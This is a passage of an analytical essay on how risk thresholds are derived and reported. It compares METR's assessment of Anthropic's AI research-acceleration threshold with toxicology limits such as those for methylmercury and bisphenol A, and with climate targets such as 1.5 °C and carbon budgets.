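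Eighty percent easily satisfies the condition that AI must plausibly account for much of the doubling. But it makes the doubling harder to establish, because the other 20% raises the baseline for progress without AI. A speed-up of 1.9 is an increase of 0.9 over the old rate. If 20% of that increase would have happened anyway, progress without AI would have been about 1.18 times the old rate, and the speed-up over that baseline is only about 1.6 (1.9/1.18). This is a rough calculation from an uncertain guess, but it shows that the same evidence can be close to the cutoff when compared with the old rate and well below it when compared with estimated progress without AI.

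METR's estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, where graders can check the result. Faster progress on these may not carry over fully to open-ended research, such as deciding which experiment to run next. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. That summary gives the central figure correctly but omits the interval, the restriction to well-specified tasks, and the fact that two was also Anthropic's cutoff.

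### What the redactions hid

Readers could examine the benchmark estimate, but METR also relied on other evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

This is better than silent redaction, because readers at least know what kinds of evidence are missing. Brinsa reports that METR thought readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged the difficulty. He defended the redactions as commercially necessary, agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the work.

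Anthropic's reason has some force, because publishing detailed evidence that helped other developers speed up could worsen the danger the threshold is meant to detect. But it is a much better reason to withhold training methods than to withhold a ratio and its interval. Mowshowitz thinks METR was implying that the redacted evidence made a stronger case for acceleration than the public evidence. Outsiders can't check this, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

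People with access to METR's findings also disagreed about the determination. Most of the team settled on a roughly twofold speed-up. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, concluded from the assessment and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

### November: met, on the basis of a forecast

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and on October 26 it had filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which describes a company's business and risks to American investors. In the first amendment to that filing, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* that the company told TechCrunch current models had not crossed it.

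*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes two statements Anthropic made a day apart. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." In the second amendment, dated November 10, it said it had determined that the company had met the threshold, based on the company's "overall rate of progress" and what it expected of future models, not on observations of current models.

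Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. The policy's wording supports this, because a single model might be able to replace the research staff, but a rate of progress describes a series of models. The policy had allowed for expected progress since at least July, so Anthropic did not invent that rule in November to suit the result.

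The basis for Anthropic's statements had nonetheless changed a good deal since February.

| Date | Measured | Chosen | Forecast | Judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 15 of 16 staff chose "<50%" after follow-up | Entry-level researcher as the standard | The model's usefulness with three months of better tools | Threshold not crossed |
| August | An indicator implying 1.97 | A cutoff of two | None in the public sentence | Not yet a factor of two |
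| November 5 (METR) | 1.9, interval 1.5 to 2.8 | A break in October 2025 | None in the estimate | About two, some 80% of the increase due to AI |
| November 10 | No new figure in the statement | Expected progress counts | Future models will bring the doubling | Threshold met |

Letting forecasts count makes sense for an early warning, since a company that waits for a clear measurement may get it only after several more generations of models. But outsiders can't check a forecast that lacks a number and a date. Anthropic's statement would have been more useful if it had included the expected rate of increase in the index, a date, and a level of confidence. Readers could then have compared the forecast with the next year's results.

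### How the result could have been reported

A risk report using METR's November figures could have put the matter like this:

> Since October 2025 our capability index has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. Our cutoff is 2, and we cannot tell from the data whether we are above or below it. We are treating the threshold as met because we expect our next models to exceed it.

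This paragraph reveals no training method, but readers can learn from it that progress has probably sped up, because even the lowest figure is above one, and that the difference between 1.9 and 2 means almost nothing. They can also see how other cutoffs would change the result. The central estimate would be well above a cutoff of 1.5, and every one of METR's analyses would be below a cutoff of 3, so the case is borderline in large part because Anthropic chose two, a choice it did not explain.

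The decision rule matters just as much. The result is "not reached" if the company uses the central estimate, but "cannot be ruled out" if it uses the upper end of the interval. Treating the interval as a rough probability distribution centred on 1.9 puts the chance of a true ratio above two at about 40%. A company that considered a missed warning 19 times as bad as a false alarm would act at 5%, so it would not have needed a forecast to declare the threshold met.

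## Deriving a cutoff step by step: toxicology

Anthropic gave no derivation for its factor of two, so critics could only argue about the number itself. Toxicologists have set limits for chemicals in food since the 1950s, and they usually publish the calculation. They start from a dose studied in animals or people and divide it by factors that allow for what the study left uncertain. The limit is still partly a policy choice, but critics can recalculate it without a step they reject.

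### Choosing a starting dose

The older kind of starting point is the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose in a study at which researchers detected no harm. It depends heavily on the study as well as on the chemical, because it can only be one of the doses tested and because small studies can miss harm. If a dose harms 10% of animals, a group of ten will show no harm about 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>), and a group of 50 only 0.5%. The smaller study is therefore likely to produce a higher NOAEL, which leads to a laxer limit.

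The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012) quantifies the problem. If none of 10 animals shows harm, the true rate could still be as high as 31%. The upper limit is 17% with 20 animals and 7% with 50. Simulations and reanalyses of past experiments suggest that the real rate of harm at a NOAEL averages about 5–20% above that of untreated animals.

The EPA prefers a newer starting point, the benchmark dose. Analysts fit a curve to the results at all the doses, choose a level of harm called the benchmark response, and find the dose at which the curve reaches it. The lower 95% confidence limit on that dose becomes the starting point. A smaller study produces a wider interval and therefore a lower starting dose, which creates an incentive to run larger studies.

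Analysts choose the benchmark response. The EPA has no general rule for the level and asks them to justify it each time. So that readers can compare chemicals, the EPA also asks analysts always to report the dose for a 10% extra risk, which is close to the smallest effect that most animal cancer studies can detect. But 10% is not the default for setting limits. Analysts can use 5% or less for severe effects, and they typically use 1% for studies of people.

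The EPA's name for the resulting limit is the reference dose, a daily amount that people, including sensitive groups, can probably take in for a lifetime without appreciable risk. The formula is

reference dose = starting dose / (UF<sub>1</sub> × UF<sub>2</sub> × …),

where each UF is an uncertainty factor, toxicology's version of a safety factor. With animal data, analysts usually divide by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. A starting dose of 50 milligrams would give a limit of 0.5. Analysts may add further factors if the study was short, found harm at every dose or left important effects untested.

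### Methylmercury: from 1 microgram to 0.1

Methylmercury is a toxic form of mercury that people take in mainly by eating fish. The American limit is 0.1 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per day, or 6 micrograms a day for a 60-kilogram person. EPA's *Methylmercury (MeHg)* (1987) derives this limit in a section that dates from 2001.

| Step | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Main study | About 900 mother–child pairs in the Faroe Islands | Chosen as the larger of two studies that found harm |
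| Abnormal test score | The lowest 5% of children | Chosen because such children are considered significantly impaired |
| Benchmark response | Another 5% of children, which doubles the number | Chosen |
| Mercury in umbilical-cord blood | 46–79 parts per billion | Calculated from the children's results |
| Mother's daily intake | 0.857–1.472 micrograms per kilogram | Converted from the blood level |
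| Uncertainty factor | 10 | Partly data, partly judgement |
| Reference dose | 0.1 micrograms per kilogram | Division and rounding |

Three large studies examined children exposed in the womb. The Seychelles study found little evidence of harm, while the Faroe Islands and New Zealand studies found effects that increased with the dose. A combined analysis of all three gave a starting dose of about 0.6, which is lower than the Faroese range even though the analysis included the Seychelles results.

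To convert mercury in blood into mercury in food, the EPA used the formula

d = (c × b × V) / (A × f × w).

Here c is the concentration in blood, b the fraction the body clears each day, V the volume of blood in litres, A the share of mercury in food that the body absorbs, f the share of the absorbed mercury that ends up in the blood, and w the mother's weight in kilograms. One of the Faroese tests, which asked children to name pictures, gave a concentration of 58, so

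d = (58 × 0.014 × 5) / (0.95 × 0.059 × 67) ≈ 1.08.

Dividing by 10 gives 0.108, which rounds to 0.1.

Anyone can check these inputs. The blood volume of 5 litres came from data on 20 pregnant women in Nigeria, while the body weight came from American data. Using the American blood volume adjusted for pregnancy, about 4.67 litres, would lower the result by only 7%.

The uncertainty factor is easier to criticise. The EPA used a factor of 3 for differences in how people's bodies absorb and clear mercury and another 3 for differences in how sensitive they are, then rounded the product to 10. The first 3 also had to account for mercury levels being about 1.7 times as high in cord blood as in the mother's blood. But estimates of the differences between mothers alone ranged from 1.7 to 3, which left little room for the cord-blood difference. The EPA acknowledged that it had no data with which to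 calculate the second 3.

Rounding also made the evidence look more consistent than it was. The EPA wrote that its candidate limits "converged on the same value" and took this as a reason not to add more uncertainty factors. Before rounding, the candidates in its table ranged from about 0.045 to 0.19. The combined analysis gave 0.06, which the EPA listed as 0.1, while a New Zealand result of 0.052 became 0.05. Rounding is reasonable for a limit that the EPA considers uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten, but the unrounded figures better show how closely the studies agree.

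The EPA found no evidence of a safe threshold within the range of Faroese exposures, and a straight line fitted the data best. If that line continued down to the reference dose of 0.1, up to about four extra children in every 1,000 would still have abnormal scores. This is a rough calculation for a typical mother, and it uses the cautious end of the interval. An exposure "below the reference dose" is below a chosen limit, which doesn't establish that it has no effect.

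The EPA had already reached the limit of 0.1 in 1995, using data from a mass poisoning in Iraq caused by treated grain. Its *Methylmercury (MeHg)* page still gives the 2001 figure and lists the chemical in step 1 of the agency's assessment process.

### How 100 became a convention

The EPA could use a factor of 10 for methylmercury because the data came from people. The traditional factor for animal data is 100, which Lehman and Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed in *100-Fold Margin of Safety* (1954). They called it "a good target but not an absolute yardstick" and admitted that no scientific or mathematical method could produce an absolute value.

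The factor of 100 stayed the same while its justification changed, a history traced in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013). An international committee on food additives adopted the factor in 1957 "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary". The committee intended it to cover differences between species, illness in the human population, the difficulty of estimating what people eat, and possible interactions between additives. By the early 1980s toxicologists were describing 100 as 10 for differences between species times 10 for differences between people, which left out interactions between chemicals.

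In 1993 the toxicologist Andrew Renwick tried to base the two tens on data. He split each into a part for how the body handles a chemical and a part for how strongly the chemical then acts. To estimate how much people differ in the first part, he had data on one artificial sweetener and six drugs. For five of the seven, the standard deviation was at most 80% of the average. On a bell curve, a standard deviation of 80% puts the 99th percentile at about 2.9 times the average (1 + 2.33 × 0.8), and Renwick chose 4 because the studies were small. He set the second part at 2.5, although the data would have supported a higher value. The two parts multiply to the original 10 (4 × 2.5).

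Renwick wrote that he had fitted the values to the existing factor of 100, so that his scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants!" A year later, an international programme changed the split for differences between people to 3.2 × 3.2 but kept the combined factor of 10.

The split was useful because a researcher who measures how people clear a particular chemical can replace the 3.2 with a measured value and leave the other factors alone. Nobody could do this with an undivided 100, since nobody knew how much of it covered each source of variation. Renwick considered the tens adequate rather than worst-case, and his tentative factors for various situations ran from 1.2 to 7,500, which undermines the common belief that 100 is a worst-case allowance.

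### One in a million

Carcinogens needed another approach. As Rodricks explains in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* (2019), American authorities had come to regard them as unsafe at any level of exposure, so no NOAEL could serve as a starting point. The alternative was to choose a risk small enough to ignore and calculate the dose that would cause it. Mantel and Bryan (1961) defined "virtual safety" as a risk of one in 100 million, without deriving the figure. In the 1970s the FDA needed a number to define "no residue" in meat from animals treated with DES, a carcinogenic growth hormone. Its chief lawyer, Peter Barton Hutt, settled on one in a million after long discussions.

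How much this change relaxed the limit depends on the curve used to estimate risks too small to observe. Mantel and Bryan assumed that each tenfold cut in dose moves the risk one standard deviation further into the tail of a bell curve. Regulators later adopted a straight line, so a tenth of the dose carries a tenth of the risk. The table shows how far each method would lower a dose that causes cancer in 1% of animals.

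| Acceptable risk | Mantel and Bryan's curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | Divide by about 270 | Divide by 10,000 |
| One in 100 million | Divide by about 1,900 | Divide by 1,000,000 |

Hutt's change raises the permitted dose about sevenfold if the curve is used and a hundredfold if the line is used. For a risk of one in a million, switching from the curve to the line lowers the dose by a factor of 37. No practical animal study could show which method is right, because it would need millions of animals. The choice of extrapolation method therefore needs a stated reason as much as the choice of acceptable risk does.

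The one-in-a-million cutoff then spread well beyond meat. For *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (1991), Kelly telephoned federal officials who used the number, and none could document its origin. Kelly notes that by then it had become a common standard for cleaning up hazardous waste, with major economic effects. Regulators did not apply it everywhere. The National Academies list cases where they accepted cancer risks as high as 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 times the cutoff, from the emissions of zinc-oxide plants and some lead smelters.

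The officials who inherited the one-in-a-million figure couldn't tell whether the reasons for choosing it for cattle hormones also applied to a waste site. Kelly's finding doesn't show that the figure is too strict, since any figure would have been a choice.

### Why two bisphenol A limits differ a thousandfold

Bisphenol A is a chemical used to make hard plastics and the linings of food cans. In April 2023 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) cut its tolerable daily intake, the European equivalent of a reference dose, from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms, a 20,000-fold reduction. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) proposed 200 nanograms the same year. Both agencies published their steps, so readers can see where the derivations differ. The table is based on the Committee on Toxicity's *Supplementary statement to the COT's position paper on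 bisphenol A (BPA)* (2026), written by scientific advisers to the British government.

| Step | EFSA | BfR |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | More of a type of immune cell, Th17, in mice | Lower sperm counts in rats |
| Starting dose in animals | 530 nanograms per kilogram | 26,000 in one study, 50,000 in another |
| Conversion to a human dose | A single factor, giving 8.2 nanograms | A range of factors |
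| Allowance for uncertainty | 2.5 × 10 × 2 = 50 | Probability distributions, combined |
| Daily limit | 0.2 nanograms per kilogram | 200 nanograms per kilogram |

In its last step, EFSA divided 8.2 by 50 to get 0.164, which it rounded to 0.2. The 50 includes Renwick's factor of 2.5 for how strongly a chemical acts in people compared with animals. It also includes an extra factor of 2, which came from the analysis of remaining uncertainty in EFSA's *Re-evaluation of Bisphenol A (BPA)* (2023).

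The starting doses differ by a factor of about 50 with the first rat study and about 90 with the second. The remaining factor of roughly 10 to 20 comes from the conversion to humans and the treatment of uncertainty. Doubling or halving EFSA's extra factor of 2 would barely affect the gap, so anyone trying to settle the dispute should look first at the effect and the conversion.

EFSA and BfR disagreed about whether the effect counted as harm. EFSA agreed that nobody had shown the extra Th17 cells to cause inflammation, but these cells play a part in diseases such as asthma and psoriasis. BfR objected that the healthy mice showed no ill effects and that researchers had found the change only in mice. A two-year study of rats had looked for more than 530 possible immune effects and found no harmful ones. Using an early sign makes sense because a regulator who waits for disease may act too late,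 but many changes in the body are harmless. More data on Th17 cells would help, but someone would still have to decide how strong the link to disease must be.

BfR had the better argument on the conversion, which is a more technical matter. EFSA relied on measurements from one or two mice at each time point, over only one hour, although two larger studies had followed animals for 24 hours and reached clearly different results. BfR estimated that this choice of data alone made EFSA's limit 10 to 100 times too low. It also pointed out that the mice in EFSA's key study lived in polycarbonate cages, which are made from bisphenol A, so the dose they received was unclear.

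The choice of limit changes the conclusion about people's exposure. BfR's *Bisphenol A in everyday products* puts adults' daily intake at 130 to 410 nanograms per kilogram, based on older data. This is at least 650 times EFSA's limit. Some adults are below BfR's limit, and the most exposed are at about twice that limit.

EFSA also changed its limit between the draft and final versions. The 2021 draft proposed 0.04 nanograms, based on a human dose of 0.93 nanograms divided by an uncertainty factor of 25. The final version doubled the uncertainty factor, but the limit still rose fivefold because the human dose had risen almost ninefold. A reader who saw only the two limits might think EFSA had become less cautious about uncertainty.

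European law helped make the disagreement visible. According to the European Medicines Agency, which also disagreed with EFSA, agencies that cannot resolve a scientific dispute must give the European Commission a joint document setting out the contested issues. BfR and EFSA also produced one. AI companies and their outside reviewers have no duty to produce such a document when they disagree.

Governments reached different decisions. The EU adopted a ban on bisphenol A in food packaging and kitchenware in December 2024. In June 2026 Britain's Committee on Toxicity adopted BfR's limit, which it considered highly but not excessively conservative. The committee judged that its own full assessment would take too long, so it reviewed both agencies' reasoning and searched for newer studies. New York and Illinois also borrowed numbers, from California's AI law, but the committee published scientific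 reasons for its choice. The FDA kept its earlier position, based on a dose of 5 milligrams per kilogram that did no harm in rodents. No uncertainty factors have been applied to that dose, so it can't be compared directly with the European limits.

### What the Red Book separated

The best-known statement of the division between assessing and managing risk is the 1983 National Research Council report, usually called the Red Book. *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* describes the legal pressure that preceded it. In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit for benzene, a carcinogen, because the responsible agency had tried to reduce exposure as far as technology allowed without first showing that existing levels posed a significant risk. After that ruling, agencies needed an estimate of the risk to justify a limit.

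The Red Book divides assessment into four steps: identifying the hazard, relating dose to response, estimating exposure, and describing the overall risk. Decisions about what to do come afterwards and can take costs and politics into account. The Red Book recognizes that the four steps also involve choices where the science is inconclusive, and it recommends that agencies write guidelines for these choices so that assessors don't make them afresh for each chemical. A default uncertainty factor is one such choice.

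*Science and Decisions*, a 2009 report from the same council, kept the distinction but recommended that assessors and decision-makers agree at the start on which options an assessment should compare. It also recommended a common approach to cancer and other harms. As Martin and colleagues describe it, a reference dose would become the dose at which the risk is no higher than a stated level, such as one in 100,000, with a stated confidence, such as 95%. These two numbers would replace the undefined phrase "without appreciable risk" and would be open to dispute. For methylmercury, officials would have had to say whether they accepted possibly four extra impaired children per 1,000, a far higher risk than the one in a million often used for cancer.

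This improves openness, but readers could take the new numbers to reflect more knowledge than anyone has. Martin and colleagues point out that many curves fit the same data equally well and differ vastly at low doses. Adoption has also been slow. In 2019 UCSF PRHE, a reproductive health programme at the University of California, San Francisco, was still urging the EPA to use a unified approach. *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* (2019) supports the general direction. It argues, much as Jeffrey did, that assessors should mainly estimate risks instead of declaring chemicals safe or unsafe.

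### What AI evaluators can borrow

The lesson about small studies also applies to AI evaluations. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of 13 cybersecurity challenges from start to finish, but if those 13 were a fair sample, its true success rate on similar challenges could still have been as high as about 25%. Evaluators could also copy the EPA's practice of reporting a standard figure for comparison alongside the figure used for the decision. For a time horizon, that might mean reporting the horizon at the usual 50% success rate and at the rate the company's threshold requires.

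Uncertainty factors are harder to borrow, because they depend on a dose scale. A regulator who cuts exposure to a tenth can expect less harm, but a model has no dose that a company could cut in the same way. The company can restrict who uses the model or how often, though nobody has measured how much this changes the risk. Dividing a test score by ten has no clear meaning either, because equal steps on a scale such as METR's time horizon need not be equal steps in difficulty.

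Toxicologists can also repeat an experiment at several doses and compare many chemicals. AI evaluators have less data than even Renwick's seven compounds provided, because there is no set of AI catastrophes to compare with earlier test scores. Any safety factor for AI would be closer to the 100-fold factor of 1954 than to a measured allowance, and a company that used one should say so. The factor would need frequent review, because a new AI model can make a test obsolete within months.

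A company can still build its cutoff from separately stated numbers. Suppose its experts believe that a model scoring 60% on some test could give a novice dangerous help. The company might subtract 10 points because users will find better tools after release, and another 10 because the next test is months away, and set its cutoff at 40%. All three numbers would be judgements at first. But after a few releases the company could check how much better tools had actually raised the scores. If they had raised them by 15 points, it could lower the cutoff to 35% without changing the other two numbers.

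## Keeping assessors and deciders apart: climate targets

A toxicologist who derives a reference dose usually both estimates the harm and picks the uncertainty factors. In climate policy, different people do these two jobs. Scientists working for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, assess the published research on what happens at different levels of warming. Governments then negotiate how much warming to allow. The IPCC's rules require its reports to be neutral about policy, so the scientists can describe the damage at 1.5 °C or 2 °C and the emission cuts needed to stay below either level, but they can't recommend either as the target.

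The 1992 UN climate treaty commits governments to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference" with the climate, but it doesn't define "dangerous" or give a safe concentration of greenhouse gases.

### How 2 °C became the limit

In the 1970s the economist William Nordhaus suggested keeping warming within the range of natural variation. He estimated that two or three degrees of warming would take the climate outside its range over the past several hundred thousand years, but called this way of setting a standard "deeply unsatisfactory". *History of the 2°C climate target* (Randalls, 2010) traces the target to rules of thumb from that period, economic models and a "traffic light" system for climate risks.

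In 1995 the German government's advisory council on global change published a calculation of how much warming was tolerable. It put the warmest global average from the warm period before the last ice age to the present at 16.1 °C and added a margin of half a degree, which gave a ceiling of 16.6 °C. The average at the time was 15.3 °C, which left 1.3 °C of further warming. Adding the 0.7 °C that had already occurred gave a total of 2 °C. The half-degree margin was a choice, and the same calculation gives 1.5 °C with no margin and 2.5 °C with a margin of a full degree.

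EU environment ministers adopted a 2 °C limit on global warming in 1996. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 referred to "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2 °C, which presented a policy choice as a finding. A year later, governments wrote the limit into a formal decision at Cancun and ordered a review that would also consider 1.5 °C.

Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues (2016), in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, argue that no scientific assessment ever defended or recommended a particular target. They describe 2 °C as a political consensus about what seemed both achievable and tolerable. Victor and Kennel (2014), in *Getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming*, were answering critics who said the number came from the science. The German calculation partly supports both views. It used real data on past climates, but the data could not show that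 people should stay within the range of those climates or how much margin to add.

Small island states campaigned for a 1.5 °C limit at Copenhagen because rising seas threatened their land, and by 2015 more than a hundred countries supported it. Between 2013 and 2015, scientists and negotiators met in a "structured expert dialogue" as part of the review ordered at Cancun. The dialogue's report rejected the idea that warming up to 2 °C was safe and called the 2 °C limit "a defence line that needs to be stringently defended". In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to hold warming "well below" 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C.

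More evidence would not have settled the disagreement between the islands and the countries that found 2 °C tolerable. Knutti and colleagues ask whether governments can take a global average when risk is high in some places and low in others, and accept that half the world will live in danger.

### Burning embers

The IPCC has to describe danger without saying where it becomes unacceptable. One chart it uses, first published in its 2001 report, has a bar for each "reason for concern". The bars change from white through yellow to red as the temperature rises, so people call these charts "burning embers". The IPCC added purple in 2014 for the highest level of risk.

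Yellow, or moderate risk, means scientists can detect impacts and attribute them to climate change with at least medium confidence. Red means severe and widespread impacts. Purple means the damage is also hard to reverse and people have limited ability to adapt. Groups of experts review the evidence and judge where each colour change belongs. The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C placed these changes as follows.

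| Reason for concern | Change in risk | Warming at which it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems, such as coral reefs | High to very high | 1.5–2 °C |
| Extreme weather | Moderate to high | 1–1.5 °C |
| Uneven distribution of impacts | Moderate to high | 1.5–2 °C |
| Total impacts worldwide | Moderate to high | 1.5–2.5 °C |
| Large abrupt changes, such as the loss of ice sheets | Moderate to high | 1–2.5 °C |

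A government that wanted to protect coral reefs could use this table to argue for 1.5 °C, and one that cared mainly about total impacts could use it to argue for 2 °C, without either disputing the evidence. Knutti and colleagues report that very hot days become about six times as common with 1 °C of warming and more than 20 times as common with 2 °C. These figures show risk rising steeply but no clear boundary, so the table's gradual colours suit them.

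The embers still depend on judgement, since experts decide what counts as "severe", and red looks alarming however it is defined. But a reader can see five separate judgements instead of one overall verdict. An AI developer could similarly chart how the risk of each kind of misuse rises with capability, then mark its own cutoff on the chart.

### Words with numbers attached

The IPCC's other device is a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. Since 2010 its guidance has given these meanings to the main terms for likelihood.

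| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so a result that is very likely is also likely, but authors should use the narrowest term they can support. They can also use "extremely likely" for probabilities of at least 95% and "more likely than not" for those above 50%.

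Confidence is a separate scale with five levels, from very low to very high. It depends on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. In the 2007 report, "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct and "very high" at least 9 in 10. The 2010 guidance dropped these figures, which were easy to confuse with the likelihood scale. A finding can now be "likely" with only medium confidence, if the calculation gives a high probability but rests on few studies.

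*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, an annual update by Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), uses this vocabulary. Three statistical methods give estimates of 1.33, 1.33 and 1.44 °C for human-caused warming in 2025, with an average of 1.37 °C. Their 90% ranges together run from 1.17 to 1.62 °C. The team rounds this outwards to 1.1–1.7 °C and calls the result only "likely", although a 90% range would normally be "very likely". This allows for errors that none of the methods includes.

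The IPCC's "likely" can be shown to be wrong, unlike the undefined "low" in some AI risk reports. If far fewer than two-thirds of the outcomes that the IPCC called likely came true, critics could show that it had been overconfident. The scale doesn't cover acceptability, though. Governments have to decide whether a very unlikely outcome is still too dangerous to risk.

### Working out the remaining carbon budget

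Once governments have chosen a limit, scientists can calculate how much more carbon dioxide people can emit before the world is likely to exceed it. Warming from carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to the total ever emitted, which makes the calculation fairly simple:

budget = (L − W − N) / k − E − F.

L is the limit, W the warming so far, N the further warming expected from other gases and particles, and k the warming per tonne of carbon dioxide. E is the carbon dioxide people have emitted since the middle of the period used to measure W, and F allows for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost.

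For an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, Forster and colleagues use 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes for k. Their figures give

(1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10) / 0.45 × 1,000 − 213 − 7 ≈ 136 billion tonnes,

counted from the start of 2026. They publish 130, and rounding can explain the difference, because 0.01 °C of warming is worth about 22 billion tonnes.

For a two-thirds chance, the calculation has to allow for the possibility that the climate is more sensitive. The IPCC's likely range for k is 0.27 to 0.63. On a bell curve with that spread, there is a two-thirds chance that k is below about 0.53, so

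0.16 / 0.53 × 1,000 − 220 ≈ 82 billion tonnes.

The published figure is 80. At 2025 emissions of about 42 billion tonnes a year, the first budget would last until early 2029 and the second until late 2027. The two results differ only in how much risk of failure someone has decided to accept.

| Input | Value | Physics or choice |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 1.5 °C | Governments' choice |
| Starting point for warming | 1850–1900 average | Scientists' convention |
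| Human-caused warming, 2016–2025 | 1.24 °C | Estimated from measurements |
| Warming from other gases and particles | 0.10 °C | Physics, plus assumptions about future policy |
| Warming per 1,000 billion tonnes | 0.45 or 0.53 °C | Physics |
| Chance of staying below the limit | 50% or 67% | Choice |
| Emissions since the middle of the decade | 213 billion tonnes | Estimated from records |
| Feedbacks | 7 billion tonnes | Physics, uncertain |

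The fourth row is the hardest to classify because what looks like a physical estimate also contains a forecast of what governments and farmers will do. The budget assumes that between 2020 and 2050 methane emissions fall by about half and sulphur dioxide emissions by about 80%. Depending on how far these emissions are actually cut, the budget could be larger or smaller by around 200 billion tonnes, which is more than the whole 1.5 °C budget.

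The stated probabilities also include only the uncertainty in k. When the team adds other uncertainties, such as how much warming past emissions have yet to cause, some of the budgets for staying below a low warming limit with high probability become negative.

The estimated budget can also stay the same while emissions continue. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) explains that the estimate remained at 130 billion tonnes after another year of emissions because scientists found that human-caused warming had risen less than expected. In November the Global Carbon Project, another research group, put the budget at 150 billion tonnes, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). The difference between the two estimates is equivalent to less than 0.01 °C of warming, although it looks large as a share of the budget.

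### When the limit counts as passed

The Paris Agreement names 1.5 °C but doesn't say how to tell when the world has reached it or define the "pre-industrial" starting point. Scientists use the average for 1850–1900 because there are few good temperature records before then. Some warming had probably happened already, and the IPCC's best estimate is about 0.1 °C. Counting that warming against the limit would remove some 220 billion tonnes of CO2 from the remaining carbon budget, making the budget negative. Knutti and colleagues note that the choice of baseline is also contentious because it affects how much each country appears to have emitted.

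Whether warming has crossed 1.5 °C also depends on the decision rule. The IPCC's latest full assessment dates the crossing to the middle of the first 20-year period with average warming above 1.5 °C. A long average prevents one hot year from counting as a crossing, but it requires ten years of data from after the crossing. The table compares this rule with some alternatives, using Forster and colleagues' figures.

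| Rule | Latest value | Has warming passed 1.5 °C? |
|---|---|---|
| Any single year | 1.51 °C in 2024, give or take 0.13 | Yes, by the central estimate |
| Average of the past ten years | 1.26 °C | No, and probably not until the mid-2030s |
| Human-caused warming in the current year | 1.37 °C | No, but around 2030 at the present rate |
| Middle of a 20-year average | Needs future data | If it happens in 2030, confirmed around 2040 |

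The single-year rule is easy to explain, but natural swings can change its result. In 2024 the temperature was about 0.15 °C above the human-caused level, and in 2025 it fell back to 1.39 °C. Estimating human-caused warming in the current year is a good compromise because it removes most of those swings without waiting for future data. Anthropic's rule that it must "observe or expect" a doubling deals with the same problem, but the climate estimate comes with a published method, a value and a range.

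Even a clear crossing of 1.5 °C would not settle what follows. According to Knutti and colleagues, it was unclear in 2015 whether a temperature target was a ceiling or a long-term goal that the world could temporarily exceed. Governments have kept the number, but its role has changed. The UN Environment Programme now calls exceeding 1.5 °C "imminent and unavoidable", as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports. It treats 1.5 °C as a level to return to by the end of the century, after a peak of at least 1.7–1.8 °C.

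### Where the separation breaks down

Governments choose the limit, and their delegates also approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line, with the scientists in the room. The scientists can refuse wording that contradicts the full report, but delegates can still get inconvenient material removed. In 2014, delegates cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from the summary of the report on reducing emissions. After several governments objected, the 2007 assessment left out an updated burning embers chart, which its authors published in a journal two years later.

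This process makes it harder for governments to dismiss a summary afterwards, because they have approved it. The full chapters also remain public, so outsiders can see what the delegates removed. Readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic, by contrast, couldn't see the redacted evidence.

Governments also control the IPCC's money and timetable, so they could influence a decision without altering any finding, by delaying a report until after the decision is made. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, describes a dispute over whether to finish the next three reports in 2028, in time for a review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Opponents want more time and say that aligning the reports with the review would politicise the science. By early December governments had agreed a budget for 2027 but had again put off the timetable, according to Carbon Brief's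 *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

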